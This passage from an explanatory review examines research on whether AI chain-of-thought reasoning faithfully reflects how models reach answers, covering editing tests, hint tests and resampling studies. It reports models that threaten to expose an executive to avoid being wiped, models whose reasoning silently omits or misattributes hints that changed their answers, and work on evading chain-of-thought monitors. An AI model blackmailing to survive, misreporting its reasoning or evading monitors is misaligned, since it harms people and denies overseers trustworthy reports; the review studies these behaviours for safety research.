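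Reasoning can also persuade people to set aside what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent with brief reasoning and 81.7 percent with extensive reasoning. The presence of reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length.

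More agreement is harmful only if people accept more wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates answers to difficult science and math problems, half of them wrong. Reasoning texts raised the share of answers that participants accepted from 57.3 to 64.5 percent. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61 to 76 percent, while acceptance of wrong ones, as calculated from the reported accuracy, rose only from about 53 to 55 percent. The paper concludes that such texts persuade without informing, although its figures suggest the opposite. With 25 people in each group, these differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to think that the reasoning mainly misled people.

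Readers may not examine the argument closely. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in reasoning about moral scenarios and showed it to 800 people. Participants often trusted flawed reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, and a confident tone made them scrutinize it less.

### Finding errors in the argument

Readers can still find errors when they look for them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to examine short solutions by GPT-5, some of which contained a planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the error 95.5 percent of the time and reported an error in 7.7 percent of the solutions that had none. But they agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from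 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the solution's format, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Judging whether a step is correct requires different information from judging whether it affected the answer. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see that 27 times 4 is not 118 without knowing how the line was produced. Finding such an error is useful because it shows that the argument as written does not support its conclusion, but it does not show that the error affected the answer. The model may not have used the line, or may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

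AI judges can find errors too, but they often fail to locate them and often report errors in flawless solutions. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 mathematical solutions that people had checked step by step and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three models from 2025 recognized the bad step 83 to 95 percent of the time when the researchers pointed them to it. When the models had to search the whole solution, they named the right step only 56 to 68 percent of the time, and they reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of the flawless solutions. Missing steps were even harder for them to detect. After the researchers deleted 70 percent of the steps in the middle part of a solution, the judges still rated its completeness at about 3 on a scale from 0 to 4.

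## Does changing the written steps change the answer?

A researcher can test the use link, the dependence of the answer on the text, without looking inside the model. She changes the chain of thought, keeps the question the same, and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for such experiments with four tests.

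### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight collections of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, the researchers cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In the mistake test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model write the rest. In one question, 30 percent of a population owned a television and 24 percent of those owners had at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population had at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67 percent.

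The other two tests concern how the text helps. Rows of dots in place of the text did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that the extra tokens help merely by giving the model more room to compute. Accuracy hardly changed when another model reworded the beginning of the text and the original model continued from there, which counts against the idea that the text helps through a code hidden in its wording.

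The table shows four of the eight collections. The truncation and mistake scores are roughly the proportion of altered texts that led to a different answer, averaged over positions in the text.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
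| Completing a passage | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer however its written reasoning was changed, but on algebra questions its answer often changed. The logic questions show that written reasoning can affect answers without making them more accurate overall. Writing it out changed many answers there but raised accuracy by only one point, so the answers it corrected must have been nearly offset by those it made wrong.

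Larger models seemed to depend less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight collections, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model writes it after the conclusion is settled. They note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no independent knowledge of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text.

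Later researchers found problems with these measurements. Xin (2026) recounts in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* that Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison of model sizes in 2024 with three model families. Small models looked far less unfaithful once the researchers corrected for each model's bias toward particular options. A model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with or without its text, whatever the text contains.

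Truncation has a further weakness, which is that the answer may stay the same because the model has replaced the reasoning that the researchers removed. Lanham and colleagues asked for the final answer in a new message, and Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, object that this lets the model work the answer out again from the question. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models, when cut off very early, continue reasoning in the space meant for the answer.

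### Editing a structure that fixes the decision

When the reasoning steps are ordinary prose, it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov and colleagues solve this with tasks where the model must first write a structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule determines the correct decision from that structure. Each edit to the structure therefore implies exactly one new decision.

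In one task, the model grades a chemistry student's answer. It marks each item on a list as true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. One student had explained why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. The model marked seven of the eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one "true" to "false", left the question and the student's answer unchanged, and had the model continue from the edited list. It gave a grade of 6, matching the edited list.

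The original 7 showed only that the list and the grade agreed. The model might have counted the items, or it might have based the 7 on the student's answer and filled in a list to match. The edit didn't change the student's answer, so a model that grades the answer directly should still give 7, while a model that uses the list should give 6.

The researchers tested twelve open models on four tasks. Besides grading, the models checked claims by answering yes-or-no questions about the evidence, tested statements against a table by writing a query, and predicted the output of short programs by listing the variables' values line by line. The table below gives the percentage of cases in which the decision matched the structure before the edit, and the percentage in which it matched both before and after. The difference between them is the percentage of cases in which the decision matched before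 the edit but not after it.

| | Grading | Fact-checking | Table statements | Program output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match before the edit, average of 12 models | 63 | 70 | 29 | 46 |
| Match before and after, average of 12 models | 46 | 46 | 22 | 23 |
| Gap for Qwen3 1.7B | 27 | 17 | 3 | 13 |
| Gap for Qwen3 32B | 10 | 35 | 10 | 42 |
| Gap for Qwen3 235B | 13 | 35 | 10 | 58 |
| Gap for Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 22 | 12 | 17 |

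Most models were rarely consistent on table statements even before the edits, so the small gaps on that task are weaker evidence that answers follow the trace than the results for program output. On program output, the largest Qwen model matched its own trace in 74 percent of cases, but it matched both the original and the edited trace in only 16 percent. Suppose a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. Given the input 3, the intermediate value is 4 and the output is 8. If researchers change the 4 to a 7, the trace implies 14, but a model that can run the program internally may still answer 8, which ignores the edited trace but is the program's correct output.

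A misunderstanding about which source to trust does not explain most of the gap in the two 8-billion-parameter models that Somov and colleagues tested. The standard instructions did not warn the models that anyone might alter the text, so they could be right to disregard a corrupted one. Somov and colleagues therefore told them to treat the structure as the ultimate truth. This helped one of them with grading, raising its score for matching before and after from 52 to 63 percent, but its fact-checking score fell from 31 to 21 percent.

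In another experiment, the models passed the structure to an external tool that applied the rule and returned the decision. Most gaps then fell below 3 points. The paper concludes that the gap arose largely because models had trouble applying the rule themselves. But the tool also prevents the models from deciding directly from the input, so the gap would close whether they had been unable to apply the rule or had bypassed it. For the programs, bypassing is the better explanation, and the paper also favors it there. The larger Qwen models were better at predicting outputs but had larger gaps.

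Training one of the 8-billion-parameter models to prefer responses that follow the edited structure made its fact-checking verdicts agree with its own checklist much more often, but did not make them depend more on the checklist. The share of verdicts that matched the checklist rose from 72 to 93 percent, while the share that matched both before and after an edit went from 31 to 29 percent.

### When the model repairs the edit

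*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tested an AI agent that works through tasks in several steps, built on the 2024 model GPT-4o. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step, let it continue from there, and had another model judge how similar the new answer was to the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same for 96 percent of science questions and 92 percent of general knowledge questions, but for only 20 percent of mathematical ones. These percentages are hard to rely on because the paper describes 500 questions but reports an audit of only 30 reasoning texts, too few to produce those three rates.

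In one case, Khanzadeh forced the agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, and it still reached its original conclusion. He counts this as a failure of faithfulness and calls such texts "reasoning theater". But he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its earlier view. If the agent wrote that the premise was wrong and then argued from the correction, its answer may have depended on the written steps, including the one that rejected the edit, so the unchanged answer alone does not show that the agent ignored them.

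*RFEval* (2026) therefore treats open and silent corrections differently. It counts a response as faithful if the model says that it is correcting the inserted reasoning, and as unfaithful if the model returns to its original line without comment. The distinction is sensible, but AI judges apply it unreliably. When Jia and Mu used an AI judge to sort responses in which a model had recovered from an inserted error, the judge classified between 4 and 89 percent as silent, depending on how they worded its instructions. Two people who sorted 500 responses by hand agreed with each other 97 percent of the time, so the difficulty seems to lie with the judge. These two people also found more silent recoveries than the judge had under its usual instructions.

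Even a silent recovery does not show that the model ignored all of its written steps. It may have ignored only the corrupted line and relied on the correct lines before it, or gone back to the question for the right number.

### Edits that a model would not write

Researchers usually write the inserted sentences themselves or take them from another model, and a sentence may have little effect simply because it fits badly with the text around it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such insertions with sentences that the model might have written at the same point. In the scenario used, an AI system that manages a company's email learns that the company will wipe it that afternoon and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

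The researchers took chains of thought that led to blackmail and inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in other contexts mostly changed the rate of blackmail very little. The researchers also had the model generate many continuations at the insertion point and picked those that expressed the same kind of thought. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An editing test with clumsy edits could therefore make a model's written steps seem to matter less than they do. Sentences generated at that point are also likely to be more specific to the situation, so their familiar style may not be the only reason they had larger effects.

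An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoids handwritten text altogether. It uses resampling, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* does, with 100 continuations from just after a sentence S and 100 from just before it. When the model starts before S, it writes some sentence T in its place. The researchers keep only the runs in which T differs in meaning from S, since a mere rewording of S would reveal nothing about what happens without it. The counterfactual importance of S is

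importance(S) = D[ p(answer given T) ‖ p(answer given S) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. The measure resembles a step's advantage, but it compares S only with real alternatives and registers any shift among the possible answers.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially heads toward 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. The model's thirteenth sentence is a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and from there the model is far more likely to end up with 19. A truncation test misses this effect because it makes the model answer right after the thirteenth sentence, before it has done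 the conversion. Likewise, across the 20 responses the researchers studied, calculations seemed to matter most when the model had to answer immediately, but when it could continue, plans and second thoughts mattered more than calculations, which often only carried out what an earlier sentence had settled.

A model may also restate a deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before its content stays out of the rest of the text. They calculate importance only from runs in which nothing similar reappears. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and more important. Part of that contrast may come from the method,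 because runs that never contain anything like a plan to threaten the executive will seldom end in a threat.

The paper presents this as a test of whether a stated reason causes the action, and suggests that the remarks about survival are rationalizations. But the remark and the threat could share an internal cause, as a barometer reading and a storm do, and deleting the remark would not remove that cause. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines only the text and that the model's internal representations may differ from it. Their result is evidence that the sentence did not influence the decision, but it does not show what role survival played.

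### Steps that look idle

Suppose a model adds up a bill, gets 42, then adds it up in a different order and gets 42 again. If a researcher deletes either calculation, the other still supports the answer. Each calculation therefore seems to have no effect, but deleting both might well change the answer. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with answers with several sufficient causes. Resilience helps only when the model repeats the same idea, not when two different arguments lead to the same answer.

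This complicates the evidence that later steps matter less than earlier ones. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, cut off everything after it, and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their measure of confidence, m, is the margin by which the model scores the correct answer above its nearest rival, and the effect of a corrupted step is

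100 × (m before − m after) / |m before|.

A value of 100 means the margin has vanished, and a negative value means the corruption has made the model more confident. The researchers call the step with the greatest average effect the reasoning horizon. They report that it falls 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain and that later steps contribute little.

Their detailed results are less uniform. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the effect peaked at the fifth or sixth of eight steps in arithmetic, and between the ninth and eleventh of twelve in a bracket-matching task. In a logic task with 16 steps, it peaked at the eleventh step for one model and at the last step for the other two, so those two showed no decay after the peak. As Ye and colleagues say, a small effect late in the chain can also mean that the earlier steps were already enough to produce the answer.

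Other evidence does suggest that the ends of long chains are often unnecessary. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the final segment saved 26.8 percent of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8 to 92.6 percent. Scalena and colleagues similarly found that models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. But a final check that usually confirms the answer will seem unnecessary on average, even if the model would have changed its answer had the check failed.

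The third model in Ye and colleagues' logic task, Gemma 2 9B, answered 99 percent of the problems correctly, and corrupting its reasoning increased its margin by about half. This increase shows that the written reasoning influenced the model, though not in the way its argument would lead a reader to expect. Ye and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the answer does not depend on the text, but text with no influence would have left the margin unchanged.

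### Difficulty, size and training

How much the answer depends on the written steps varies most clearly with how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu inserted errors into correct chains of thought by Gemma 2 9B and had the model continue directly from the error instead of asking for the answer in a new message. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3 percent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 percent on a collection of harder reasoning problems. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, respectively.

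The kinds of error differed between the collections, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of error across them. Wrong numbers misled the model in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school problems and 64.5 percent on multi-step arithmetic from the harder collection. Jia and Mu used only questions that the model had answered correctly, which leaves out many of the hard ones. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats this practice as a source of bias and scores all of a model's texts instead. It also adds a placebo edit that preserves the meaning, to check that the answer stays the same when it should.

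Jia and Mu conclude that a chain of thought "carries no signal" on easy tasks because the model ignores it. This confuses the use link with the production link, since a text can report a simple sum accurately even if the answer does not depend on the text. They say elsewhere that their method does not test whether the text reflects the internal computation.

Xin studied a task that models can hardly do without writing. The prompt shows four letters in four boxes and lists a series of swaps, and the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and checked whether the later steps and the answer followed from it. The smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion parameters) followed the edit 16 to 18 percent of the time, and the largest (14 billion) followed it 97 to 100 percent of the time. No model returned to the correct sequence in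 more than 6 percent of cases. When models had to answer without writing anything, even the capable ones did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

Some of the increase with size is trivial, because a model that cannot keep track of the boxes cannot follow an edit either. Xin therefore separately examined the problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. The smallest model, in the version further trained as an assistant, followed the edit in only 44 percent of these problems, compared with almost 100 percent for the largest.

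This seems to contradict Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on their text. Both results make sense if models rely more on the text for tasks they can't do without it. A larger model can answer more science questions outright, so its chain of thought matters less there. But none of Xin's models could carry out four swaps internally, and the larger ones were better at using what they had written. Somov and colleagues' experiments show the same contrast. The largest models mostly had small gaps in grading, which requires counting up the list, while the largest Qwen models had the biggest gaps on programs that they could run internally.

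According to Xin, Scott Emmons and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to argue that models struggle to evade a monitor that reads their chain of thought when the task requires one. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the premise that some tasks require a chain. It argues that, for tasks that consist of one long sequence of dependent steps, replacing the chain with any text prepared without reading it reduces the model's accuracy to what it could achieve with no chain, however developers trained the model. Even when accuracy depends on what the chain contains, the chain may not be a true record of what the model calculated. In Xin's experiment, the models relied on an arrangement that they had never calculated.

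These results may not carry over to the strongest current models. Editing experiments require control over the text a model reads as its own reasoning, and Somov and colleagues point out that most closed models do not allow this. Xin's largest model is small by the standards of late 2026. A frontier model may do more than four swaps internally, so researchers might need longer problems to find the point at which it depends on the written steps.

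The effect of training is less clear than that of difficulty. In Xin's experiment, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters followed edits about equally often before and after the later stages of training, but Xin had switched off their thinking mode. Jia and Mu found that a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 followed inserted errors less often than the other models they tested. Such training may teach a model to check its work, which would make it more accurate but also make it look less dependent on its written steps.

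Developers could instead reward a model directly for high scores on these tests, but *CRoS* (2026) reports that this can make the written reasoning worse. Models rewarded when truncation changed their answers learned to write less informative chains of thought. Under two such rewards, 27 and 30 percent of the chains explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74 percent under the paper's own method. Models rewarded for changing their answers after an inserted mistake explored fewer possibilities and corrected themselves less.

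## Is an explanation unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer?

Some tests edit the chain of thought to see whether the answer depends on it, but another common test changes the question instead. Researchers add a cue that favors one answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and keep the cases in which the model switches to B. They then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor. According to Zaman and Srivastava, most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful are based on tests of this kind.

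### How often models mention the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percent. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and when it led them to a wrong option, they wrote detailed arguments for that option.

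In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

More recent studies often find higher rates of acknowledgment, but the rates vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that option after a hint given in words. An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent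 for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference.

Users often see only the final response, which mentions hints less often than the reasoning does. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a misleading sentence to medical questions. Models mentioned it in 81 to 98 percent of their reasoning texts but in only 7 to 90 percent of their responses. Among the responses that left the sentence out, 61 to 88 percent had adopted the wrong answer when the sentence merely asserted it, but only 2 to 15 percent had when the sentence gave made-up clinical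 evidence.

### What counts as a mention

Only the first part of the hint test is causal. Researchers control whether the prompt contains the hint, so if a model chooses B more often when the hint is present, the hint influenced its answers. This does not show that the hint caused every switch to B, because models pick tokens partly at random and may switch without it. It also does not show whether the hint affected the answer directly or through the text the model wrote before answering. In the second part, researchers read that text for a mention of the hint, and readers disagree about whether it contains one.

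*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways. A computer search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgment in 74.4 percent. When a panel of AI judges also examined the texts without such phrases, the rate rose to 82.6 percent. The 69.7 percent in the earlier paper came from a stricter judge, which decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table compares the results of the phrase search and the strict judge for each hint.

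| Hint | Phrase search | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favors the answer | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contain the answer | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from a key obtained without permission | 87.7% | 79.4% |

In an example from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but the strict judge does not, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. But the test includes only cases in which the answer changed after the hint. If the hint caused the change, the model did not arrive at B independently, so its text misreports the hint's effect even though it mentions the hint.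 A text can also mention a hint that had no effect, for instance because the model would have switched to B anyway.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, cues about a person's preferences, such as a political leaning. When an answer followed the preference, they counted the reasoning as disclosing this only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model disclosed this less often when the cue came from a software tool than when the same words were in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a summary of it. Gema and colleagues note that even a stated decision does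 not show that the reasoning caused the answer.

### The dispute over omissions

The first version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, from July 2025, used results from hint tests to argue that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". The results support the claim that they are not sufficient, since a reader who had only the chain of thought would not learn about the hint. The paper requires an explanation to disclose all the relevant causes of the answer, so by this standard a chain of thought that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful.

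nostalgebraist objects that people also leave out many influences when they explain their decisions, because they are unaware of them or because a full list would be too long. The tests cannot compare the text with the model's actual reasoning either, because nobody knows what that reasoning was. The comparison with people is fair for minor influences, but the hint test picks out influences strong enough to change the answer. If an applicant's postcode changed the decision on her loan, an auditor would want to know, however many other details the explanation could reasonably leave out.

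In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava replied to the paper that an explanation that omits the hint may simply be incomplete. Any short account of a network's computation has to leave things out, which is different from misdescribing them. They ran the hint test on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three collections of reasoning questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and black squares that marked the correct options in worked examples and also the suggested option. For each combination of model, collection and hint, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in about 80 percent or more of the cases where the answer switched.

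They then run two other tests on these flagged texts. One replaces the text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other makes the model unlearn one written step at a time and checks whether the answer it gives without a chain of thought changes. The table combines all the hints and collections, with figures calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Switched answers that did not acknowledge the hint | Flagged texts that passed the dots test | Flagged texts that passed the unlearning test |
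|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93% | 24% of 4,570 | 26% of 3,155 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 41% of 745 | 76% of 400 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 48% of 273 | 77% of 122 |

The hint test flagged 2,503 texts by Llama 3 8B, but the researchers could use only 273 of them in the dots test, largely because many of the others were empty or contained only end markers. An empty text leaves out the hint but contains no explanation to judge, so the 99 percent figure for this model is poor evidence that its explanations are unfaithful.

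Passing the other two tests is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem. The dots test checks the use link, so a text that affects the answer can pass even if its claims are false. A text passes the unlearning test if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer, so a long text can pass easily. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that a text's influence on the answer and its faithfulness do not always go together.

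The AI judge in Zaman and Srivastava's hint test was unreliable for individual texts. They checked 100 texts by hand, and the error rates they report imply that they found 16 texts that acknowledged the hint and the judge found 14, but only 5 texts were on both lists. They therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and the results were similar.

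### One mention among many attempts

If a model leaves out a hint only because its text is incomplete, Zaman and Srivastava argue, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. They then estimated how likely it was that at least one of k texts would acknowledge the hint. If c of the n texts they kept do so, this probability is

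1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 for 16 texts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, more attempts hardly helped.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise under the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. But the probability that at least one of k texts acknowledges the hint can never fall as k grows, and it can be high even if most texts omit the hint. In the original test, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17 percent of its switched answers on one collection of science questions. If each new text had the same chance of doing so, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of 16 did. Gemma acknowledged the metadata in only 0.4 percent of its switched answers, which would give a 7 percent chance for 16 texts.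 A fixed chance for each hint would therefore produce roughly what they found, a steep rise for the professor hint and almost none for the metadata, whatever the reason for the omissions.

A user also normally gets only one explanation. Suppose 15 explanations argue for B from the facts of the question, and a sixteenth cites the professor's opinion as decisive. The sixteenth shows that the model can report the influence, but not that the other 15 came from the process they describe. Zaman and Srivastava accept that their measure cannot settle individual cases.

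### Hints that act through the text

Their mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect from its indirect effect through the text, is stronger evidence. It used only texts that contained no words from the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly nonzero for all three small models on all three collections, so the text carried some of the professor's influence without mentioning the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, the texts written after the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

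The blog post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a hint could act this way. While a model reasons, it makes many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to reconsider a step, and the hint slightly shifts the odds of each. A sentence in favor of B might have a 5 percent chance of appearing without the hint and a 10 percent chance with it. Over a long text, these nudges can add up to a different answer, although no single sentence looks odd.

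The post's experiments used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that had adopted a professor's wrong answer without mentioning the professor. The experimenters copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. In general, the more they copied, the more often the model reached the professor's answer. Only the copied text could have caused this increase.

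But the experimenters had chosen texts that ended in that answer, and any such text may lead the model toward the answer it ends in, whether or not a hint shaped the text. Other results in the post connect the effect to the hint more directly. The sentences that most increased the rate of the hinted answer tended to be the ones the hint had affected most. Words that express doubt or a change of direction, such as "maybe" and "wait", were rarer in texts written after a hint.

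Linzmayer and Elhadad ran the same kind of test on 40 medical reasoning texts that never mentioned the misleading sentence. When the sentence gave made-up evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through the text. When it only asserted the answer, this happened almost three quarters of the way through. They had no comparable texts written without a misleading sentence, so part of the later rise may reflect when models usually commit to an answer.

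### Hints that the model has to work out

According to the nudged-reasoning post, models leave out hints because mentioning them usually does not help them answer. If so, models should write about a hint when they need to reason about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the evaluation organization METR, tests this prediction. METR gave models math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a puzzle. In 21,272 responses, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

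METR calls a text faithful in a relaxed sense if it does either. By this standard, a text can be faithful and still be wrong about where the clue came from. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text describes steps from the clue to the answer but falsely attributes the multiplication to a dream.

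Models often left out hints that they could understand without writing anything, which fits the idea that they write down what they need. Need doesn't fully explain what they write, though. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that eleven models tended to reason openly about a hint even when they could have followed it silently. The paper suggests that later stages of training may have created this habit, and warns that training a model against a monitor could remove it.

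METR also had another model guess from the reasoning and the answer whether a response had relied on a clue. It caught 99.3 percent of the responses that had relied on one and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the rest. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to need no written reasoning, so a text can be good evidence of a hint's influence (an index, in Peirce's terms) without mentioning the hint. Detection was probably easier because the models could not solve METR's problems without a clue, and a correct answer without a sound derivation looks suspicious. In the nudged-reasoning experiments, models that could easily answer the question on their own often accepted the biased argument.

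### Omission and falsehood

Reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete, false or both, and the hint test does not distinguish these cases. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, which leads a model to recall a real fact that supports B, and this fact leads it to answer B. The model's reasoning is incomplete because it omits why the fact came up, but it is right about what led to the answer. If the opinion instead settled the answer directly and the model then wrote an argument that played no part, the words "so the answer is B" are false because they present the argument as the reason for the answer.

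*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives an example that combines an omission with a falsehood. A model calculates the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimeters, and the prompt falsely states that these add up to 32. The model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the prompt's statement, and so present a copied number as the result of its own addition.

Some explanations are right about one cause but misleading about the cause behind it. The nudged-reasoning post describes an experiment in which a model evaluated job applicants. An applicant's gender and ethnicity affected how often the model wrote that the person was too senior for the role, and these remarks affected the evaluation. The model's reasoning was right that seniority counted against the applicant, but a reader would wrongly infer that anyone with the same experience would have been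 treated the same way.

Hint tests cover only the influences that researchers think to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* planted nothing and asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, so at least one answer did not follow from the facts about X and Y. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that asserts a wrong cause from reasoning that omits an important part of the decision. In the second case, the model states nothing false about the cause, but a reader still could not predict from the text what the model will do.

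The November 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* replies to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous, even if hint tests overstate it. It grants that frequent mentions of the hint do not show that the other written steps mattered or that the text names every important cause, but it still treats infrequent mentions as a sign of unfaithfulness. Infrequent mentions do show that readers cannot rely on the texts to reveal everything that decided the answer. They do not show that the reasons given are false, because that depends on what the model computed as it wrote them, which a hint test does not examine.

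## Does matching internal activity show that explanation and answer share a cause?

Some researchers read a model's activations because editing the prompt and the text cannot show whether its written reasoning and its answer come from the same internal process. They check whether the answer is already present in the activations while the model is still reasoning, or whether the same internal features are active when it answers with and without reasoning.

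### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. They collect activations for many inputs, label each input with the property, train the classifier on some of these examples and test it on the rest. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that if the probe is inaccurate, the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to read it.

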